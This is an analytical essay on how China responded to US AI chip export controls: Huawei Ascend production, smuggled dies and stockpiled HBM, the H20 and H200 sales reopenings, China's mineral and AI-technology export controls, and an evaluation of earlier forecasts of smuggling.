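Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend AI chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, according to Patel and colleagues. Many of the parts were foreign, so this increase is not evidence of equally rapid growth in Chinese production. US rules barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, yet it made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that Huawei obtained through front companies. Epoch AI identifies one of these as Sophgo, through which Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and reported the matter to the authorities. It says it complied with the rules.

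Shipments of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2024 and 2025 are poor evidence of what China could make, because TSMC's dies would have been enough for both years even if a fifth of the chips had failed in assembly. A 910C contains two dies and the older 910B contains one. The Ascend chips shipped in 2025, 653,000 of them 910Cs, needed about 1.5 million dies, and those shipped in 2024, mostly 910Bs, needed between 0.5 and 0.8 million. SMIC made some of the dies, and Huawei kept some of TSMC's for later, so TSMC's actual share of the dies used was below 100%.

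The memory was mostly Korean. On 2 December 2024 BIS announced its controls on HBM but gave exporters until the end of the month to comply. Samsung sent China 7 million stacks that month. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million in all, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. In 2022 BIS had refused a transition period for chipmaking equipment because it expected this kind of stockpiling.

The 904,000 H100e that ChinaTalk counts as Chinese-made therefore probably include a lot of Taiwanese silicon and Korean memory. Chips made with these foreign parts add to China's compute, but making them is closer to smuggling than to domestic substitution. Huawei cannot keep making them once the stocks of foreign parts run out, which Epoch AI expects to happen in 2026.

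### Huawei's output in 2026 and its roadmap

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's production for 2026 from the memory available to it. The exact mix is uncertain, particularly the smuggled part.

| Chip | Memory | Estimated units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory that is not HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
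| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of these chips use no HBM. The 950PR reads its memory half as fast as the 910C does, so Huawei designed it to process prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic, rather than to write answers. It could work well alongside Nvidia's H20, which has the opposite strengths.

This workaround makes it possible to estimate the offset for the HBM control alone. In 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that China could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM, but only about 300,000 with CXMT's memory. In H100e, those figures are 3.8 million and 0.23 million. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends comes to 0.88 million H100e, so

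offset = (0.88 − 0.23) / (3.8 − 0.23) ≈ 18%

The result depends on a forecast of what SMIC could have produced. It also leaves out whatever part of CXMT's HBM production is a response to the control. Still, slower memory, stockpiles and smuggling seem to have replaced only a small part of what the HBM control took away.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce about 23 million H100e in 2026, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. But in one year, Huawei would make nearly twice as much compute as China has legally imported in total, by ChinaTalk's estimate.

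The Ascend 950 does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei plans to double performance with the 960 in 2027 and again with the 970 in late 2028. SMIC will probably increase transistor density by only about 20% over that period, so Huawei will have to use larger dies or put more of them in each chip. Either change makes a finished chip more likely to fail. The 970 would come close to Nvidia's B200 four years after the B200 appeared.

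Huawei is also connecting more chips together, with up to 8,192 in a system planned for the end of 2026, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. This suits mixture-of-experts models, which can be spread over many chips, but distant chips in such a large system have to share links. From 2030, Huawei plans to stack layers of logic in its Ascend chips, a method it is trying first on phone chips. The export controls don't cover most of the machines used to bond the layers.

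If Huawei uses only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI expects it to produce around 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. If China's memory makers expand very quickly, Huawei might reach 12 to 18 million in 2030, still less than Nvidia is likely to make in 2026.

Other Chinese companies are growing too. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its own AI chips, and at least nine Chinese makers have passed 10,000 in shipments or orders. In August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) projected that domestic chips would make up nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market this year. That share is a poor measure of how fast the industry is growing, because it also rises when imports stop. If a country buys a million foreign chips and a million of its own, and then loses access to the foreign ones, its industry's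 share doubles to 100% even if it makes no more chips than before. Beijing also raises the share by discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips.

### What China had already planned

China's main state fund for the chip industry, known as the Big Fund, raised about $20 billion in its first round in 2014 and $28 billion in its second in 2019. A third round followed in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. The rounds have come five years apart, so a third was due in 2024 with or without the US controls, and only its size may be a response to them. The fund's managers have been slow to spend the money after earlier corruption scandals, according to American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026). Late in 2025 the government set up a venture fund meant to mobilise up to 1 trillion yuan, but that fund also covers other advanced technologies and will invest over 15 to 20 years.

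China's share of world chip production rose by as much as 18 percentage points during 2023, but the plants that opened so soon after the controls cannot have been a response to them either, because a chip plant takes years to plan and build. SMIC was already selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022, so it must have learned to make them with repeated exposures before the rule that October. Brookings (2020) described Chinese companies as more than a decade behind in almost all their chipmaking capacity but already expanding it aggressively.

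Government money had not been enough to get Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and chipmaking machines. The government wanted domestic chips to supply 70% of the market by 2025, but they reached about 30%. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese toolmakers had only 10% to 15% of their home market for chipmaking machines before the controls. Their share rose to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above the official target of 30%. CSIS attributes the rise largely to the fear of losing foreign supplies. This is some of the best evidence that the controls sped up the switch to Chinese machines, because decades of government pressure had achieved much less. However, most of the new sales are probably of machines for older kinds of chips, and the Chinese share is much higher in etching and thin-film deposition than in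 lithography.

Huawei's own plants are another clear response. In late 2018 Huawei and Apple were the only companies selling phones with 7-nanometre processors, and TSMC made the chips for both, according to an earlier CSIS article. While Huawei had access to TSMC, it had little reason to build advanced plants. By 2024 its network of plants was spending $7.3 billion a year on foreign chipmaking machines, up from almost nothing in 2022, according to *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024). More than half of the machines came from American companies. Some went to firms that were not on the US blacklist but were building next door to blacklisted firms. Huawei had lost access to TSMC before October 2022, though, so it was responding first to the earlier restrictions.

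The government has also created demand for Chinese chips. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Several cities give start-ups vouchers for renting computing power, but these help Chinese chipmakers only if the start-ups use them to rent Chinese chips. Some provinces have reportedly cut electricity bills for data centres that use domestic chips, because those chips need more power than Nvidia's for the same work.

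### Why China bought more machines

In *Throwing sand in the chips*, a study from the European Commission's research service, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) tried to measure how the controls changed trade. They used monthly exports from the United States, the EU and five Asian economies between January 2017 and August 2024. They compared the change in exports of restricted products to China after each round of controls with changes in exports of the same products to other countries, and in exports of unrestricted chip-related products to China. The first comparison allows for changes in world supply, and the second for general changes in trade with China.

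| Exports to China | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| American chips | −22% |
| American chipmaking equipment | no significant change |
| Equipment from the other six economies | +66% |
| Equipment from the EU | +139% |
| Equipment from Japan | +65% |
| Equipment from Taiwan | −38% |

The increase of 66% was worth about $11 billion a year. It became large only after about eight months, and most of it followed the second round of equipment controls, which took effect in November 2023. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in Chinese demand for broader families of products, their coefficient fell from 0.508 to 0.313, which reduces the estimated increase to about 37%.

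China bought more chipmaking machines overall. American equipment exports did not fall significantly, so China was not just replacing American machines with European and Japanese ones. Its industrial policy explains some of the increase, but so does the staggered timing of the controls. Chinese companies could see that the Netherlands and Japan would probably follow the United States, and they had time to buy first. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that in 2024 they bought about 90 of ASML's immersion machines, the most capable deep-ultraviolet kind. In the short run, then, a control on machines can increase a rival's capacity if it covers only some machines or gives warning of the next rule. The trade data do not separate machines for advanced chips from those for older ones, so they don't show how much of the new equipment could make an Ascend.

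### Do Chinese firms invent more when they are cut off?

Patents offer another way to look for acceleration. Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, measured how closely the two countries' technologies are connected by how often their patents cite each other. Let a be how readily American patents cite Chinese ones, relative to how readily they cite other American ones, and let b be the same ratio for Chinese patents citing American ones. Their two measures then simplify to

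decoupling = 1 − (a + b) / 2

China's dependence on the United States = b − a

Han and colleagues found that the United States and China became steadily more integrated in technology from 2000 to 2021. China's dependence on the United States peaked around 2009 and then began to fall, long before the chip controls. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) reports that by 2025 Chinese patents were more likely to draw on Chinese science than on any other country's.

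Han and colleagues then compared each Chinese company with itself over time, as its field became more or less decoupled. In results presented in 2022, an increase in decoupling equal to the change between 2000 and 2019 was associated with 12.4% more patents a year later. But productivity was 2.3% lower after two to three years, and the return on invested capital fell by 0.6 percentage points. The patents were not cited significantly more often. Han and colleagues conclude that companies were reinventing what they could previously have learned from abroad. Someone counting only patents would see faster innovation, although the companies were worse off.

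Studies of the Entity List, the American blacklist, measure the effect of export controls more directly. In a World Bank paper, *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) matched 182 blacklisted Chinese firms with similar firms that were not blacklisted. Blacklisting reduced the number and quality of a firm's patents, and the decline came entirely from firms that had worked with American inventors. Chinese firms in upstream fields, which produce inventions that the blacklisted fields use, produced modestly more patents. Han and colleagues also found gains in upstream fields.

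A poster, *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, reports the opposite for the blacklisted firms themselves, whose innovation improved. It also reports gains among their Chinese suppliers, led by state-owned companies. If the state-owned companies gained most, government money and orders may have contributed as much to those gains as the loss of American technology did.

The three studies agree on gains upstream but disagree about the firms the United States targeted. The upstream gains only loosely match what has happened to Chinese toolmakers, because the first two studies define "upstream" by patent citations rather than machine sales, and most of their data come from before October 2022.

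### If SMIC had bought advanced lithography in 2019

In AI Frontiers, Chris Miller describes a counterfactual in which SMIC had extreme-ultraviolet machines from 2019 and became second only to TSMC in advanced AI chips. He also thinks better machines would have made it easier for CXMT to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Suppose that with unrestricted machines the invented country's first home-made chip would have cost $15,000 instead of $50,000, and each further thousand chips would have raised the cost of the next chip by $1,000. It would then have made 15,000 chips even while foreign ones sold for $30,000. That is more than the 11,250 it makes under both restrictions, so the controls have slowed its industry compared with having no restrictions.

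SMIC might not have cut its costs that far. Samsung and Intel both have extreme-ultraviolet machines and still trail TSMC, although Miller expected SMIC to overtake them with Chinese state support. SMIC would also have needed customers. Without any restrictions, Huawei could have stayed with TSMC, and Chinese developers could have kept buying from Nvidia, which once dominated their market. In Miller's scenario, SMIC would have had the machines to make AI chips, but it would have had to compete for orders that it now gets because its customers have no other supplier.

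American Affairs goes much further and calls the American choke-point strategy a failure. Its best evidence is about toolmakers. It argues that Chinese chip plants would have remained reluctant to use inferior Chinese machines if they could have relied on foreign ones. It expects that by 2028 every new plant in China could use Chinese machines for half of its equipment. A control on machines can therefore hold back SMIC while helping its Chinese suppliers.

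The controls have probably sped up China's toolmaking while slowing its production of advanced AI chips. Whether better tools eventually make up for the lost chip production depends largely on lithography. CSIS cites reports that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, has built an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine with parts from older ASML machines. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce advanced lithography machines in earnest until after 2030. Until then, better Chinese machines for etching and deposition mainly help SMIC get more out of the lithography machines it has already bought from ASML.

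## What China did when sales reopened, and what it restricted in return

The US government has reopened Nvidia chip sales to China twice, for the H20 in July 2025 and for the stronger H200 after December 2025. Both times the Chinese government kept most of the chips out. Chinese developers had turned to Huawei partly because they had lost Nvidia, and they never got their old supply back. The reopenings are therefore only a partial test of whether responses to a restriction reverse when it ends.

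### The H20 after July 2025

Nvidia had weakened the H20 chip to comply with the 2023 rules, and sold $4.6 billion worth in the quarter to 27 April 2025. In April, the US government began requiring export licences for the chip. In July it promised to grant them, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue in return. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to 26 October.

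China's internet regulator responded almost at once, summoning Nvidia on 31 July to explain whether the H20 contained a backdoor, a hidden means of tracking the chip or shutting it down. Nvidia said it did not. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for exported chips to report their location. That proposal was meant to catch smugglers, but it gave Beijing a reason to distrust chips that Nvidia sold legally. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" had also offended senior officials, and that regulators then pressed companies to stop ordering. In November, according to Reuters, Beijing told data centres built with state money to use only Chinese AI chips.

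### The H200 in 2026

President Trump said on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200, which does nearly seven times as much arithmetic as the H20. From January, BIS reviewed applications case by case. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they go to China through the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff.

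By the middle of July 2026, only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to congressional testimony by Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The number of licensed buyers was nonetheless growing (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The US government does not seem to have been stalling, since The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

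ByteDance and Tencent received their first Nvidia H200 chips in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. The American licences allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that those chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which cannot supply the electricity to run them.

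In November, AsiaOne reported that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved imports on that scale. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. She also said it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume, but gave no reason. Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics" were changing the company's market (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)). He could have meant the actions of the US or Chinese government.

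The figures for sales and stocks are hard to reconcile. At an illustrative price of $30,000 per H200, $2.4 billion in sales would cover 80,000 chips, which fits deliveries of about 10,000 each to several companies. But the estimated stock of 600,000 chips would cost $18 billion. Nvidia may have booked some of those sales elsewhere, for instance where server makers bought the chips, or the stock estimate may be much too high.

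If the estimate is right, Beijing has been forgoing a lot of compute. An H200 counts as about one H100e, so the chips in Hong Kong would add more than a fifth to the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates China has. They would equal about two-thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

### Who turned the chips down

Sacks complained in December 2025 that the Chinese were rejecting American chips, but he did not distinguish the government from the companies. The events of 2026 suggest that it was mainly the government rejecting them, since ByteDance and Tencent took H200s as soon as Beijing let them.

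Prices in China also suggest unmet demand. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* cites a late October price quote for a server with eight H200s that was roughly triple the price a year earlier. It also cites a university tender that listed H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $60,000. This evidence is thin, since a quote isn't a sale and AI servers may have become more expensive everywhere. But the earlier price dates from October 2025, when no one could legally export an H200 to China. If the American approvals had relieved the shortage, the price should have fallen since then.

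Beijing has rationed the chips that the United States allowed Nvidia to sell, although Lutnick and Sacks assumed that Chinese companies would buy them. This weakens the view that limited sales keep China dependent on American technology. A company with 10,000 H200s has about five times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3, so it can train a large model on them, but it still has to buy Huawei's chips for much of its other work. The sales then add to China's compute without taking customers from its chip industry, as in the hypothetical country whose government protects home production.

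Reopening sales has so far failed to win back the Chinese customers who were cut off, but this does not show that steady sales would have failed. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s between the chip's launch and April 2025, and Beijing mostly let them.

### Why Beijing might refuse compute it needs

AsiaOne gives the simplest explanation, which is that Beijing wants to depend less on American technology. Chinese chipmakers need orders to provide an alternative. That would explain both the rule for state-funded data centres and why the government let in some H200s but not 600,000.

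Security fears probably played a part as well. Officials who believe Nvidia's chips may contain a kill switch would want to keep them out of important systems, and the American licensing arrangement, which routes every chip through the United States, is unlikely to have reassured them. However, the same government let resellers offer smuggled Nvidia chips fairly openly for years. Chinese customs officers reportedly began a crackdown only in October 2025, after the regulator had told companies to stop buying the legal chips. If backdoors had been the only concern, the crackdown should have come much earlier.

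Washington's actions have strengthened Castro's argument about uncertainty. The US government banned the H20, allowed it again three months later, and then approved the much better H200. Less than a year after that approval, Nvidia stopped shipping the H200. A company that had planned its data centres around it would now be looking for a replacement. But doubt about future supply is a reason to develop an alternative, not to refuse chips that are available today. When Chinese companies expected to lose high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, they bought all they could. If uncertainty were the main motive, Beijing should have let them stockpile H200s too.

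Beijing may also have been bargaining. It discouraged purchases of the H20, and within five months Trump offered the H200, which from Beijing's side looks like a reward for refusing. It might hope to get Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or other concessions the same way. But the sequence doesn't show that anyone planned it, and AsiaOne attributes Trump's decision to his summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Huang. Beijing would also have had less reason to tell state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips if it were only holding out for better terms.

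Observers could tell these motives apart if the United States made an offer that addressed only one of them. For example, a binding multi-year supply agreement would remove much of the uncertainty but leave Huawei facing the same competition.

### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China has also restricted its own exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths. Gallium goes into radar and power electronics, and germanium into optical fibre and infrared sensors. Manufacturers use rare earths, a group of 17 metals, mainly in strong magnets for cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

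| Chinese measure | What the United States or its allies had just done | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium | The Netherlands published limits on chipmaking machines three days earlier | In force |
| 3 December 2024: ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | BIS tightened the chip controls the day before | Suspended until 27 January 2027, but sales to the US military remain forbidden |
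| 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earths | Trump announced tariffs on most of the world two days earlier | In force |
| 9 October 2025: licences for five more rare earths, and for some foreign products that contain Chinese ones | BIS extended its blacklist to companies that blacklisted firms own by half or more | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Global Rift makes clear that China paused only the rare earth controls of October 2025, not those of April. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) is easy to misread on this point, because it describes both sets of controls together and then reports that China paused "the measures". Exporters still need a licence for each sale of the seven metals controlled in April, which include the dysprosium and terbium used in the most heat-resistant magnets. The pause on the gallium ban has a separate end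 date and legal basis, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports. While that pause lasts, American buyers remain subject to the licensing system of 2023.

Under a licensing system, the ministry can reduce supply without announcing a ban by taking longer to approve applications. In the spring of 2025, carmakers in several countries ran short of magnets, and a few shut down production lines. American and Chinese negotiators met in London in June. In early July the United States lifted a recent restriction on selling chip-design software to China, and later that month it promised to license the H20. Lutnick said the administration had included the H20 in the deal over magnets.

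If Lutnick was right that China had bargained for the H20, the mineral controls changed the American restriction itself, which smugglers and Huawei could not do. At the earlier rate of sales, the H20 would provide about 45,000 H100e of compute a quarter. But Beijing then discouraged companies from buying the chip, which is odd if it had just bargained for it. Chinese negotiators may have cared more about the design software. Or Lutnick may have been defending a decision made for other reasons, since Sacks justified it as a way to take customers from Huawei.

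China won broader concessions with its October 2025 controls. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, the United States suspended its new blacklist rule and its port fees on Chinese ships for a year, and cut one of its tariffs by ten percentage points. The agreement did not change the performance thresholds for chips, and the H200 decision came about a month later. The truce may also have restrained Washington since then. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put off blacklisting more than 100 Chinese companies, according to a Shenzhen city bulletin, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026).

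The December 2024 ban is the clearest case of retaliation for compute restrictions, because it came one day after them and applied only to the United States. The July 2023 measure was probably retaliation too, although the ministry said it was not aimed at any particular country. Tariffs explain the April 2025 controls better than compute restrictions do. The October 2025 controls responded to an export control, but that control affected blacklisted companies in every industry.

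China also retaliates in disputes that don't involve chips. In August 2026, it responded to American measures on telecoms equipment, drones and forced labour by tightening export controls on drone parts and sanctioning seven American companies, among other steps, according to *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026) by CISTEC, a Japanese trade-security centre. Even without the chip controls, China would probably have used its rare earths as leverage in the 2025 tariff dispute, since it reportedly withheld them from Japan as early as 2010.

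### Talks about closing Chinese models to foreigners

In June and early July 2026, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai) to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) attributes this to three unnamed people familiar with the talks. Two of them said the limits might cover both open and closed models, and might apply only to future releases. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who may fund AI start-ups.

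Nobody described how such limits would work. At a meeting in May, Chinese legal experts had proposed sorting open-source AI into tiers. Developers would only have to notify the government about basic tools, would need a security review for more advanced technology, and could not publish the most sensitive models, or could release them only within China.

The Straits Times' account points to causes other than chips for the limits on models that Beijing was considering. Chinese officials feared that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos, a model very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, against China. Washington had also just imposed limits of its own. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using Mythos and Fable. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone until the order was eased for Fable.

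### The draft controls of October 2026

The proposal the ministry published on 16 October was milder than the talks had suggested. It would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biotechnology. Public comment closed on 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies, including transfers already under way.

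The Chinese journalist 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out the thresholds. A model's core technology would need an export licence if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- Its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable in the world.
- Its developer trained it on data that China classifies as important.

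Figures from DeepSeek's engineers imply that training V3 took about 250 billion operations per token × 14.8 trillion tokens = 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The first threshold is about 27 times that. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the limit on parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, does not, but 荣 places it in the top ten.

The draft changes little for most of these models, because it excludes technology that is already public. Foreigners can still download K3 and V4-Pro. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so Baidu would need a licence to install it in a foreign customer's data centre, but not to let foreigners use it over the internet.

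The exemption does not cover unpublished models. A commerce ministry spokesperson told reporters that publishing restricted AI technology as open source would qualify for an automatic licence, which the ministry would grant more or less on filing (凤凰网, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). A lab could therefore still release its next flagship model, but it would have to file with the government first. The ministry would also have a licensing procedure in place that it could later make less automatic.

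### What provoked the draft

荣 argues that the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, was an important impetus for the policy. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in the summer of 2025 and agreed in December to sell itself to Meta. Beijing began an investigation within two weeks and blocked the sale the following April. The wording of the draft supports this explanation. It requires companies to register when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign control, and the last of these describes the Manus sale almost exactly. China had also revised the same catalogue in August 2020, two years before the chip controls, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok. That revision added the technology behind personalised recommendations.

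Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, saw the draft as a sign that the trade truce was fragile, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026). The ministry called the draft routine and said it was not aimed at any country. It had said much the same about gallium in 2023, so the denial is weak evidence of its intent. But the draft also covers solar and biotechnology, which suggests a broader aim of protecting industries in which China leads or is catching up.

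Compute restrictions had some influence on China's revised export control list. Cui Fan, a trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), linked the revision to foreign limits on China's research. The list restricts methods for designing AI chips with side-by-side or stacked dies. Chinese chipmakers need these methods more because they cannot buy the best lithography machines. The ministry also promised automatic licences to Chinese companies that build their own data centres abroad or have chips made in foreign plants. Without those licences, China's controls would have hindered its own companies' efforts to get around American controls.

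The United States also provided a template for the rules. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled model parameters at the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it too exempted published models. China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 reached goods made in other countries, as the American rules on foreign-made chips do. China might have wanted such powers anyway, but it could point to American practice when it adopted them.

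The chip shortage may have made Beijing more lenient about open models. If Beijing had banned downloads, labs as short of capacity as Moonshot was in July could not have taken over the foreign users whom other companies now serve, and many of those users would have been lost. The ministry said it was lenient in order to support open-source development.

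## How well forecasters anticipated these responses

Analysts predicted smuggling, domestic substitution and more efficient training before the best-known examples appeared. Most did not say when these responses would come or how large they would be, which a government needs to know to prepare. For example, a few thousand smuggled chips a year would supply one modest lab, while several hundred thousand are a substantial part of China's compute.

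A fair test counts only predictions written before the outcome was known, not descriptions of things that were already happening. The forecasts below come from researchers and officials whose work people still cite. People tend to cite forecasts that came true, so this sample probably overstates how accurate forecasters were.

### Warnings without numbers, 2020 to 2024

In February 2020, more than two years before the chip controls, Flynn's CSET paper *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* warned that restricting AI chips before chipmaking machines would lead China to build its own chip industry. Flynn cited the mid-2010s U.S. ban on Intel supplying Xeon processors for China's Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. China used processors of its own design instead, and TaihuLight was the world's fastest computer for two years. Flynn concluded that the ban had given Chinese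 chip designers experience and hundreds of millions of dollars that would have gone to Intel.

Flynn correctly predicted that China would replace American chips, but gave no date or quantity. The prediction applied if the US restricted chips but not the machines used to make them. That condition was never quite met, because BIS restricted both in October 2022. Flynn also expected controls on machines to keep China dependent on foreign suppliers for its AI chips. That held through 2025, when Huawei still relied heavily on Taiwanese dies and Korean memory.

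Gregory Allen drew a different lesson from the Xeon ban in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, which he wrote days after the October 2022 rule. China's National University of Defense Technology had kept building supercomputers with banned Xeons, which it bought through shell companies. The ban had therefore already led to both substitution and smuggling.

Allen expected smuggling to continue. He pointed out that the new rule did not cover Chinese-owned companies in other countries, and imagined Chinese cloud companies ordering 10% more chips than they needed for their foreign data centres and smuggling the surplus home. BIS closed that gap a year later. But he did not mention that a Chinese company could leave the chips abroad and use them remotely, which by ChinaTalk's estimate now gives China more than twice as much compute as smuggling. He also did not suggest that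 Nvidia might slow the links between its chips to get around the rule, as it soon did.

Allen was too optimistic about the controls on chipmaking machines. He thought China would find them especially hard to evade, and that without American engineers and spare parts SMIC's advanced plants might have to slow down or stop. He also doubted that other advanced plants would open soon. But in 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC, and by 2024 Huawei's own network of plants was spending billions of dollars on foreign machines. Allen had noticed the main reason his expectations might fail, which was that Chinese companies were buying machines far faster than demand justified. He said the consequences were not yet clear, and gave these purchases too little weight.

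CSIS later revised its view of the controls in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which concluded that DeepSeek's success partly reflected failures in how the United States had implemented them. It named large-scale smuggling and chips from Huawei and SMIC as the two things the United States had to prevent.

In November 2024, Gupta and colleagues argued that better software was eroding the controls, a trend that others had underrated. Their main example, Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, was already public, and so was DeepSeek's V2, with which they compared it. Their timing seems the best of all because DeepSeek released V3 the following month, but they did not predict that a Chinese lab would come close to the American leaders within weeks.

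They predicted that poor software would be the biggest obstacle to using Chinese chips, and DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips supports this prediction. They also thought Chinese hardware could match American chips "in due course", which is too vague to score. Their broadest claim was that further restrictions would not be enough to limit China's progress in AI. Testing it would require knowing how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited chips.

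### A smuggling forecast with probabilities

Grunewald and Aird (2023) wrote *AI chip smuggling into China* in October 2023 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. They thought only hundreds of restricted chips would reach China that year. For 2025, their central estimate was that smugglers could bring in 5,500 chips if they attempted it on a large scale and the United States took no new measures against them. The 95% interval was 150 to 200,000 chips, and they put the chance of more than 25,000 at about 20%.

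The Brier score is a common way to grade a probability. It is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Smugglers almost certainly brought in more than 25,000 chips in 2025, since Epoch AI's 90% range for that year starts at 110,000 and ChinaTalk's at 123,000. The 20% forecast therefore scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. A forecast of 80% would have scored 0.04.

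A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. A forecaster who correctly gives events a 20% chance will still score 0.64 on about a fifth of them and 0.04 on the rest, for an average of 0.16. It would take many such forecasts to judge whether Grunewald and Aird were unlucky or too cautious.

Their 95% interval probably missed the true number, even though its top, 200,000 chips, was more than 1,300 times its bottom. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 19 out of 20 such intervals should contain the true value. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is 280,000 chips and ChinaTalk's is 216,000, but both are uncertain, and the true number could still be below 200,000. If its logarithm follows a bell curve fitted to each published range, the chance of that is about 28% on Epoch AI's figures and 41% on ChinaTalk's.

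The central estimate of smuggling was too low by a factor of about 40 or 50. The forecast assumed no new countermeasures, but BIS extended its chip controls to 43 more countries two weeks after the report appeared. The extension should have reduced smuggling, which makes the underestimate look worse.

Grunewald and Aird had nevertheless described the main method quite accurately. They modelled two kinds of operation:

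- Many shell companies place small orders with distributors. They estimated that this would bring in 1,500 chips in 2025.
- A few real cloud companies act as fronts and buy in bulk from Nvidia or a server maker. They estimated that this would bring in 14,000.

If the allegations in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases are true, both resemble the bulk-buying operation. Epoch AI attributes about 80,000 diverted chips to the Supermicro case alone, although over more than one year. Grunewald and Aird forecast well below 14,000, partly because they felt that large-scale smuggling would be harder in practice than it looked. The model's estimate was already too low, and their caution made the forecast less accurate.

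The forecasters also did not underestimate how many chips would be available to smugglers. They described 200,000 chips as about 4% of the restricted chips that manufacturers would produce in 2025, which implies a total of 5 million. Their central estimate was therefore that smugglers would get one chip in 900.

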